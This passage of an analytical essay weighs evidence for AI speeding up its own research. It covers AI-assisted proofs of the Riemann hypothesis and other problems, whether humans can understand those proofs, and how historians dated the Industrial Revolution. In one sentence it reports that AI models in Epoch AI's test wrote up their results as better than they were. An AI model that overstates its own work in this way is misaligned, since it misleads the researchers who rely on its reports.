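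A backlog of unused research can make steady progress look like a speed-up. Suppose research is good enough to lower the loss by 0.05 every year, but a laboratory applies none of it for two years. It then solves its problems and applies everything within six months. The loss falls by 0.125 in those six months, 0.1 for the two lost years and 0.025 for the current half-year, which is a rate of 0.25 a year. The chart shows no progress for two years and then progress at five times the true pace of research, though research never sped up. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. That seems right, and the weaker change in Anthropic's loss, which had never gone flat, is some evidence for the backlog explanation. A backlog can only be used up once, so if this explanation is correct, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly.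 Pachocki thinks the opposite could happen, with AI helping to bring a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027.

TasteVal suggests that today's AI is good enough at research to cause a large acceleration, at least when it chooses experiments on a problem that somebody has already set. Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Model, the successor to the *AI 2027* forecast. The model's probability that better choice of experiments alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. Their problems have quick feedback and answers that are easy to check, so they suit AI better than much of the research in a real laboratory.

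AI models did much worse when Epoch AI tested their ability to invent. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent one that people had invented and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

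The two tests are compatible, because AI may be able to speed up the many routine experiments that improve a known method while people still supply most of the new methods. Google DeepMind's figures also suggest a division of labour, since about 88 percent of its code changes in October still needed a person to steer them or contribute. By Amdahl's law, the overall speed would then depend heavily on how much of each change the person had to do, which the 88 percent figure doesn't measure.

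*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, published by The News International in November, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The October report gave AI less credit. Things may have changed in a few weeks, but both statements could also be true of the same laboratory. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI, and AI's help could be why the index kept rising at its old rate. Naam thinks AI companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace. On this reading, the self-improvement loop would already be running at Google, but no break in the record would show when it began.

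The next year or so of data should help distinguish between the explanations for Anthropic's faster trend. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster pace made possible by reasoning training will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training uses a sizeable share of all computing power and can no longer grow faster than the rest. If late reasoning training caused Anthropic's acceleration, its scores should also start to rise more slowly. If AI caused it, the scores should keep rising at least as fast while the models improve, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further within a year. Even a steeper slope wouldn't prove an intelligence explosion, because Ord showed that measurements over a limited range can't confirm one.

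## Would humans be left behind?

Even if AI research is speeding itself up, people may not be left behind in every sense of the phrase. Machines might do the work better than people, work without people's help, or produce results that people can't understand. Any of these can happen without the others. A calculator multiplies better than anyone, but somebody has to decide what to multiply. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, so people can also be essential to something they don't understand. Good's prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make is about the second sense, whether machines could work without people's help.

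AI companies are a confusing test case because AI writes most of their code while people still direct much of the work. Mathematics is a clearer case because mathematicians can check a proof and look up when it appeared.

### What people did and what AI did

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They found proofs and wrote them in ordinary English within the contestants' time limits. People had written the six problems, already knew the answers and marked the proofs. Five school students beat the models with full marks.

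AI then began to answer open questions in mathematics. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave ChatGPT a conjecture and received a proof that used a method new to mathematicians. In July 2026 an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that dates from 1939. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

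In August a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't, but according to Anthropic it found a new partial result, wrote it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together, according to Klainerman, and the computing cost many millions of dollars.

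On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Mowshowitz's October post *New Math from OpenAI* explains that OpenAI's staff had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on more than 370, about 9 percent. People had posed the problems and chosen which to try, and the model did nearly everything else. About 45 percent of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, but none of the three had Lean code (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

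The proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed much more human help. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude and announced it on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account and reports that the work began with a result from OpenAI's October release and ended on 16 November. Alpöge wanted to combine two very different ideas that already worked together in a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. Then, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

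Alpöge gave one example out of tens, and thought it alone would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. To study the primes up to some number X, Claude suggested chaining together about √X copies of an advanced construction called a theta lift. If X is a million, the chain has about a thousand copies.

Few people had expected a proof so soon. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were still expecting one around 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz warns that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date.

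Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson describes in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem dates from the late 1970s and concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly, but the proofs show that no method of adding and multiplying can quickly find the permanent. Since two companies' systems both solved the problem, the result probably didn't depend on one mathematician's guidance.

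### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge published the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Several independent checking programs had accepted the proof by the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge first said a written version ran to over 250,000 pages, but later admitted this was a joke and the real length was 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading 60,000 pages at twenty pages a day would take more than eight years.

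Lean users cut the code by about a fifth within days. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, along with a longer edition that is easier to read. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the short version proves the same theorems and passed every check.

The day before, the mathematician Paul-Olivier Dehaye had also started using AI agents to write a version that he expected to be much shorter than the original, but Anthropic's rewrite overtook him overnight. In *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, Dehaye (2026) reports that people then merged more than 2,000 changes into the readable edition without making it noticeably shorter. He thinks it needs a larger step, and he still doesn't find the proof elegant.

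A shorter proof can still be very hard to understand. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three companies' AI systems, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses stated without proof.

### Results that their authors can't explain

Until recently, anyone who wrote a correct proof of an important theorem almost certainly understood it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, no longer assumes this. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission must now include a video of an author explaining the work. No author may submit more than five papers, and the conference publishes every submission under its authors' names.

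These rules are good evidence that some authors produce results they don't understand, because the committee probably wouldn't ask for hundreds of videos to guard against a rare problem. But the rules don't show how often this happens. An author could memorize an AI-written script for the video, though answering questions afterwards would be harder. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in either of the two previous years, even with the limit of five.

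Alpöge is an extreme case. He says he released the Riemann proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics in it. On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". But the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) also says that the "required state of rigorous human understanding" is still to come, and it doesn't announce a prize.

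People may well catch up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts took only weeks to unpack an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that Aaronson expects the ideas in the full proof to take years to distil. The ideas in some human proofs are also hard to extract. Klainerman and others have proved that certain black holes are stable in well over two thousand pages, and Klainerman says he can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that reveals why it works.

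But people can only catch up if enough of them keep learning mathematics. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medalist, worries that AI could cause mathematicians to lose their direct experience of understanding (Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026)). Klainerman has a similar worry about doctoral students, who usually learn to do research by extending other people's work and can now ask AI to do that for them. If AI keeps producing proofs faster than experts can unpack them, the backlog will grow even though people could understand any single proof.

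### When did mathematical research pass to machines?

The answer depends on which meaning of "left behind" we choose, and on how strictly we apply it.

| Meaning | Test | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI is better | It reaches gold-medal standard in a school contest | July 2025 |
| AI is better | It settles a famous problem that had defeated experts for decades | July 2026 |
| AI is better | It helps prove the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 |
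| People aren't needed | AI solves many open problems from a single prompt each | October 2026 |
| People aren't needed | AI also chooses the questions and builds new theories | Has not happened |
| People don't understand | Nobody can check the whole proof by hand | 1976 |
| People don't understand | Nobody, including the author, can explain the main argument in full | November 2026 |
| People don't understand | Experts still can't explain it after years of study | Too early to tell |

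The contest result is a poor test of research because somebody already knew the answers. The later dates for when AI became better than humans are only four months apart, and observers already disagree on which to choose. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* compared the Navier–Stokes result in September to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to look back on the November proof as the moment "when we realised that AI had overtaken humans". A historian could easily treat all of this as one date, the second half of 2026.

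The 1976 date refers to the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check far more cases than a person could. But they had designed the method and could explain why it worked, so they understood their proof much better than anyone yet understands the Riemann proof.

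Whether research still needs people is the least settled of the three questions. The October release shows that AI can often do research without people once they have chosen a problem. The Riemann proof came a month later and still depended on an expert's guidance, so the hardest problems may have needed people for longer. That difference could also be temporary, since Claude had failed at the Riemann problem in August.

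### Chess and the human partner

Many people expect humans to remain the scarce partner in such teams. They argue that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, good questions and good judgement will become more valuable, because there will be many more proofs to direct towards a purpose.

Chess supported this argument at first. A year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov helped launch a form of the game in which each player could consult a computer. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he described a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Teams of people and computers beat even the strongest chess computers playing alone. The winners, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers, beat grandmasters because they were better at getting the computers to examine the right positions.

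That advantage didn't last. Chess programs kept improving, and within about a decade even a strong player could add little of use. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days for each move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

A person who helps a game-playing program can start to make its play worse as the program improves, even if the person's own skill stays the same. Suppose a program chooses a bad move in 5 percent of positions. Its human partner corrects half of these mistakes but also replaces 1 percent of the good moves with bad ones. Together they play a bad move about 3.5 percent of the time, so the person helps. If a better program chooses a bad move in only 0.5 percent of positions, the same person raises the rate to about 1.2 percent.

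People might stay useful for longer in mathematics than in chess. A bad move can lose a game, but a bad suggestion for a proof wastes only time and computing power, because the proof checker rejects false proofs. Somebody also has to decide which mathematical questions are worth asking, whereas the rules of chess fix the aim. Klainerman thinks this choice, and the invention of new concepts, will remain human. He points out that the Navier–Stokes solution, although impressive, involves a very contrived flow that teaches us little about real fluids. He would rather know whether fluids behave well in all but exceptional cases, which neither people nor AI can yet prove.

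His best historical example is algebra. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then used the symmetries of the solutions to explain why, and created a theory that changed the whole subject. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof. AI is extremely good at settling questions like Abel's, which are clear and have a large literature to draw on. None of the results of 2026 yet compares with Galois's theory, although it might take decades to recognise one that does.

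Klainerman wrote this in October, when he also thought that handing all theorem proving to AI was still a long way off. That seems much closer after November. Jacob Tsimerman, another Fields medallist, predicted in July that within a few years AI would also be superhuman at proposing conjectures and useful definitions. If he is right, mathematicians may have about as long as the chess teams did, or less.

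### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil expects people to avoid being left behind by merging with the machines. In the book chapter published by The Kurzweil Library, he predicts that after the singularity there will be "no distinction" between human and machine, and that the result will still be a human civilisation. On this view, it would make little sense to ask whether machines had overtaken people, because the technology would be part of us.

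By his dates, however, AI would exceed human intelligence about fifteen years before the merger. People would be behind until then, and the merger would depend on what AI and its owners did in those years.

The merger would also be very unequal. Kurzweil expects the non-biological part of our intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of the century. The brain would then do almost none of the thinking. The person would have kept up only if the enlarged mind was still the same person, and measuring its abilities can't settle that. People who stay unenhanced can also take little comfort from his view.

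Working with today's AI isn't a merger in this sense. If Claude's thinking had been part of Alpöge's own, he would presumably have understood the proof when he published it.

### Beyond mathematics

AI had an unusual advantage in mathematics, because a correct proof is easy to recognise. Suppose an AI system gets a hard problem right once in a hundred attempts. In 500 attempts, it has a 99 percent chance of producing at least one right answer, and a perfect checker will find it. If the checker also accepts 2 percent of wrong answers, about five right answers and ten wrong ones will pass, so an answer that passes is probably wrong. Without a checker, somebody has to choose among the 500 answers by other means.

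Checkers matter in training too. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. That seems right for parts of AI research, such as making a program run faster. But a new training method may need months of computing before anyone knows how well it works, whereas the full set of checks on the short Riemann proof took five hours. A checker also can't determine which abilities a laboratory's next model ought to have.

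Even in mathematics, a proof checker can't confirm that a formal statement means what people intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had agreed on the Lean statement long before the proof appeared. A theory with new definitions would have no previously agreed statement, so people would have to judge the definitions.

Medicine has good tests, but a clinical trial can take years. History, law and politics often have no agreed tests. AI may improve more slowly in these fields, and people will find it harder to tell when it has become better than they are.

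People could lose work to machines before anyone proves the machines are better at it, since employers don't need that proof to use them. A bank that replaces its loan officers with a cheaper program no longer needs them, whether or not the program makes better loans.

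## Could historians fix a date afterwards?

Historians of AI will know how the transition turned out, and they may be able to read records that are secret now. The Industrial Revolution is probably the best test of how much such hindsight helps. Economic historians have been trying to date it with national growth figures since the 1960s. If they still disagree, claim (b), that later observers cannot agree when a transition happened, becomes more plausible for AI.

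### The take-off that flattened

In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of Britain's long-run growth. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, quotes their view that there was a "crucial change" after 1785, when output per head began to grow at more than three times its average rate for the rest of the eighteenth century. Their view matched the traditional account, in which new machines and factories started modern growth within a few decades. By Deane and Cole's figures, output per head rose by 87 percent between 1760 and 1831.

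About twenty years later, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the growth figures down. Crafts argued, for example, that Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index. He estimated that output per head rose by only 29 percent between 1760 and 1831.

| Period | Growth of British output per head, percent a year (Crafts) |
|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.31 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.01 |
| 1780–1801 | 0.35 |
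| 1801–1831 | 0.52 |

Someone whose records began in 1760 would see growth start almost from nothing around 1780. Earlier figures make those years look more like a recovery after two bad decades.

If Britain's economy grew more slowly than historians had thought, it must have started out larger, because their estimates of its mid-nineteenth-century size had hardly changed. Wrigley calculates that Crafts's growth rates make national output in 1760 about 60 percent larger than Deane and Cole had supposed. Much of the growth that people had credited to the Industrial Revolution must therefore have come before it.

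Total output still shows more of a break than output per person. Crafts estimates that it grew by 0.69 percent a year in 1700–1760 and by 1.32 percent a year in 1780–1801, with most of the increase due to faster population growth. A historian of British power might therefore choose the 1780s, while a historian of living standards would find little special about that decade.

In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts later raised his estimate of industrial productivity growth above those of the 1980s, though it is still below the older ones. He used new evidence that more people already worked in industry in the middle of the eighteenth century than he had assumed. Fewer workers can then have joined industry later, so more of its growth must have come from higher output per worker.

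The date also depends on the country. Wrigley argues that England followed the Netherlands by about a century. Around 40 percent of the Dutch labour force worked in agriculture in the 1670s, a share England reached only around 1800.

Thomas Malthus lived through the change without recognising it. In 1798 he published his argument that population tends to outgrow the food supply, just as it was ceasing to apply to his own country. This is good evidence for claim (a), that people inside a transition do not notice it, because Malthus was an expert on what was changing.

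### A new date of 1600

In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) looked much further back, to try to find when productivity began to grow in England. Productivity here means how much the economy could produce from the same land, labour and equipment. They circulated the paper in 2021, revised it in 2024 and published it in 2025.

Nobody measured national output in the Middle Ages, so they worked mainly from two better records, the population of England and the real wages of unskilled building workers, both averaged over decades from 1250 to the 1860s. In a farming economy with a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less than the one before, so wages fall as the population grows. The simplest version of their model is:

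w = φ + a − αl

Here w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, and φ is a constant. The slope α measures how strongly a larger workforce pushes wages down. They estimated it from the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages or technology. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gave a slope of 0.70. If the population doubles and productivity stays the same, wages should fall by about 38 percent. If the population doubles and wages don't fall, productivity must have risen by about 62 percent.

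Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the population and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. Productivity had apparently not grown in three centuries. Later in the seventeenth century, however, wages were higher than expected for a population of that size, based on the earlier relationship between population and wages.

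Bouscasse and his co-authors estimated when productivity growth first changed, allowing for any decade from 1550 to 1800. The most likely date was 1600. But their simple model gives only a 60 percent chance that the change came before 1640 and a 73 percent chance that it came before 1680, so even this date is uncertain by several generations. They fixed the later break, which represents the Industrial Revolution, at 1810 in advance rather than estimating it.

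Their estimates of the growth rates depend on what the model includes.

| What the model includes | Productivity growth per decade before 1600 | From 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Land, labour and capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| The same, with land becoming less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

They prefer the last version, because steam engines gave people energy that didn't need much land. Horses need pasture and firewood needs forests, but coal comes from under the ground. Energy use in England and Wales rose about elevenfold between 1700 and 1850, and nearly all of the increase came from coal. Growth becomes almost five times as fast in 1810 if we count the escape from dependence on land as higher productivity, but only two and a half times as fast if we count the same events as a separate change in the structure of the economy.

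The start date of the faster phase also changed between drafts. The original abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), puts it around 1810. A draft by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) puts it in 1770, and the 2024 revision returns to 1810. The estimate for the beginning of growth stayed at 1600.

Bouscasse and colleagues' productivity curve hardly changed when they moved the first break from 1600 to other dates, ranging from 1550 to 1760, so historians could agree on the curve without agreeing on a date. But they don't fully agree on the curve either. The economic historian Gregory Clark's figures show English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the difference to an error in Clark's earlier series.

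The estimated start of growth has thus moved from 1785 to 1600, partly because Deane and Cole measured output per head, while Bouscasse and his colleagues measured productivity. The revisions spread the change over a longer period, but they didn't remove it. By 1850 Britain clearly had the most productive economy in the world, and no earlier economy had used energy on that scale.

This supports claim (b) if an acceptable date has to fall within a generation. But productivity in the disputed period grew by only 2 percent a decade, or about half in total between 1600 and 1800. If AI capability doubled every year, it would grow by as much in seven months, so historians who disagreed about the same amount of growth would propose dates much closer together.

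### Separate eras or one curve?

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, argues that world growth has had distinct eras. He fitted world output since two million BC with several exponential curves, each growing far faster than the one before. A new way of living starts as a tiny part of the economy, keeps growing at its own rate and eventually becomes the largest part.

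Hanson tried simply adding the curves. He also tried combining an old economy x with a new economy y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where a large value of a makes the transition sharp and a value near zero makes it very gradual.

| Era | Doubling time, adding the curves | When it became the largest part | Doubling time, flexible formula | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
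| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| An intermediate phase | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions fit well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, but their dates for when industry took over differ by 117 years. Hanson also repeated the flexible fit using only data up to 1900. The doubling time for industry was almost the same, at 6.4 years, but the estimated takeover date moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that his method estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

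Historians could also date an era by its first signs. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750. At that time, the world economy took about a century to double. If science led to the industrial era, historians could trace that era's beginnings to at least 150 years before industry became the largest part of the economy.

A future transition would be easier to date if growth followed Hanson's pattern of eras. If the next transition sped up growth by as much as the earlier ones did, the economy would double about every two weeks. In his example, the change first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had since two million BC. Even historians who disagreed about the formula would probably date that transition to the 2040s.

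The economist Michael Kremer had proposed a reading without separate eras. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. He also assumed that, for most of history, better technology led to more people and not to richer ones. If p is the population and c is a constant, these assumptions give:

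dp/dt = cp²

The percentage growth rate is then cp, so it rises in proportion to the population and growth is hyperbolic. His data roughly fit this. Between 10,000 BC and 1960, the population grew about 750-fold and its annual growth rate rose about 450-fold, from 0.0045 percent to 2 percent. Kremer also found that among societies isolated from one another, those that began with more people grew faster, which supports his explanation for the growth as well as the hyperbolic pattern.

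In a post for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, David Roodman applied the same idea to world output since 10,000 BC and added random shocks such as plagues. His best estimate is that the curve reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years. On a suitable chart, the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle ripples". On this reading, historians would find no break to date before the curve's end, and the end itself can't be the date of a real event because output can't be infinite.

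Random shocks also make the timing very uncertain. When Roodman simulated alternative histories from 10,000 BC, all with the same tendency to accelerate, output exploded by 3000 BC in one and had still not exploded by AD 5000 in others.

Yet Roodman concluded from his own model that nineteenth-century growth had broken with the past. He fitted the model to data up to 1700, simulated many paths forward, and found that actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of them. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each of those forecasts used all the earlier data. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts.

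Hanson's curves fit his data much better than a single hyperbola, which had an average error of 10 percent. But his model has more adjustable parameters, and the ancient data are too weak for a close fit to mean much. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel found that Kremer's estimates for the period between 10,000 BC and 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book. He found almost nothing to suggest that the Industrial Revolution continued an ancient hyperbolic trend, and thought a one-off transition fitted the evidence at least as well.

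A modest error in one ancient figure can reverse the apparent trend in population growth. Kremer's table gives a world population of 170 million in AD 1. On that figure, the doubling time fell from about 1,850 years before AD 1 to about 1,130 years between AD 1 and 1500, so growth sped up. If the true population was 50% larger, the doubling time rose from about 1,670 years to about 2,040, so growth slowed.

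Christiano accepted much of this in a reply to Garfinkel, but thought it did little to favor either distinct eras or continuous acceleration. He argued that the idea of distinct eras comes largely from folklore about the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The much better data since 1500 show growth speeding up over a long period and fit three exponential curves badly. A mixture is also possible. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,100 years, then gradually accelerated and became hyperbolic only around 1700.

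We can't tell from the ancient evidence whether history has eras. But the best-recorded change, in the nineteenth century, stands out even against Roodman's single curve, so a later break could also stand out despite a long record of acceleration.

### Dates people have already proposed

Historians of AI will also find plenty of announcements. Klainerman and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes several from leaders of AI companies.

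| Date | Speaker | Words | Apparent criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Elon Musk | "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." | Being at a point of no return |
| June 2025 | Sam Altman | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." | Having passed that point |
| July 2026 | Sam Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity." | None given in the remark |
| Summer 2026 | Elon Musk | "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." | AI beats people at many tasks |
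| 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's founder | "standing in the foothills of the singularity" | A much larger change lies just ahead |

According to Axios, Musk had been making a similar argument since January 2026. His stated criterion is too loose to support a date, since computers were already superhuman at arithmetic in the 1940s. Hassabis's foothills metaphor is more careful, but it doesn't give a date either, because foothills have no clear edge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the problem by speaking of "the AI exponential", which doesn't imply a starting date.

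Bauschard used a clearer criterion to propose six days in November 2026: AI produces new knowledge, some of which helps build better AI. But AI met that criterion years earlier. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions that AI found better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the basic calculation in those networks, in 2022. Bauschard could reply that the scale is new, but then he would need to say what scale is enough.

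All three company leaders have a commercial interest in these claims. Altman and Musk run competing AI businesses, and Hassabis became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2026. Investors who believe the singularity has begun have a reason to back these companies, because it would make their products among the most important in history. Axios reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a company founded to build self-improving AI, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

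The company leaders' remarks are better evidence of what they wanted to say in 2025 and 2026 than of when AI research changed. Their claims could still be true, and they know more than most people about what their systems can do. But Altman later said that humanity was still "on the eve" of the singularity, which is another reason not to rely on the earlier remarks.

### What might prevent agreement

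Historians would still disagree on some points even with perfect records. If people use "singularity" for both a point of no return and a period of rapid change, records can't settle which one to date, so historians would have to choose a definition first. Because any threshold is vague, they would then arrive at a range of dates, though possibly a narrow one.

Different measures can also give different dates. Real wages in England fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, even though productivity was rising, because the population grew so quickly. A historian who relied on wages would therefore date the Industrial Revolution later than one who relied on productivity. The disputed breaks in AI progress, which range from mid-2024 to early 2026, differ partly because they are based on different measures. With better records, historians could date each break more precisely, but the dates might still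 differ.

Of the obstacles to fixing a date, missing records are the one that better record-keeping could reduce most. Bouscasse and his co-authors had no population figure for the 1530s, relied on manor and tithing records for earlier decades, and lacked figures for England's capital stock before 1760. Historians of AI could have similar gaps because companies had deleted models or experiment logs. Those gaps would be permanent, whereas Anthropic could one day release the evidence it removed from METR's report.

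Observers also change their standards, as they did after computers became good at chess, and the same could happen with mathematical research. Historians change theirs too. Deane and Cole looked for faster growth in national output, whereas for Wrigley the important change was the escape from an economy limited by what the land could produce. Good records can show later readers exactly what an AI system could do in 2026, so they don't have to judge that by what impresses them. But they will still have to decide which abilities matter.

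### Records worth keeping

Researchers could study six centuries of English productivity because people kept recording the pay for roughly the same kind of unskilled building work. AI has few records like that. Developers often stop using a test once models get nearly everything right, and switching to a new one makes it hard to compare the latest models with older ones.

Laboratories could keep their old models and run the same tests on all of them every year. This would help to separate gains due to better models from gains due to better tools. Suppose a 2025 model scored 40 percent on a test when it was new, and a 2026 model scores 70 percent with better software and more time. If the old model scores 55 percent under the new conditions, half of the apparent gain came from the conditions. The tests would have to stay private so that new models couldn't learn the answers in training, and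 include some tasks far too hard for any current model. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is a good start, but it covers only one ability.

A record of how long each round of self-improvement takes would help to date any acceleration. If successive rounds took 8, 8, 8, 6, 4 and 3 months, the speed-up would begin with the fourth round, two years into the record. But laboratories often work on several models at once, so they would have to agree on when a round starts and ends. The most useful date is probably the day researchers first use a new model to help build its successor. A public release can come months later, for reasons unrelated to research.

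Historians would also want to know how much research AI does without people, but a single percentage could mislead them. Suppose AI chooses 950 small experiments in a project, while people choose 50 other experiments and make 10 large decisions. AI has made about 94 percent of the choices, but people may still have set the project's direction. A better record would list who proposed each experiment, who approved it, who interpreted the results and who decided what to do next. Historians could then each calculate a date from the same record, even if they disagreed about which of these tasks mattered most.

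Most historians would probably accept a few months as the date if, during those months, the rounds became shorter, people stopped making the main decisions, and scores on the fixed tests began to rise faster.
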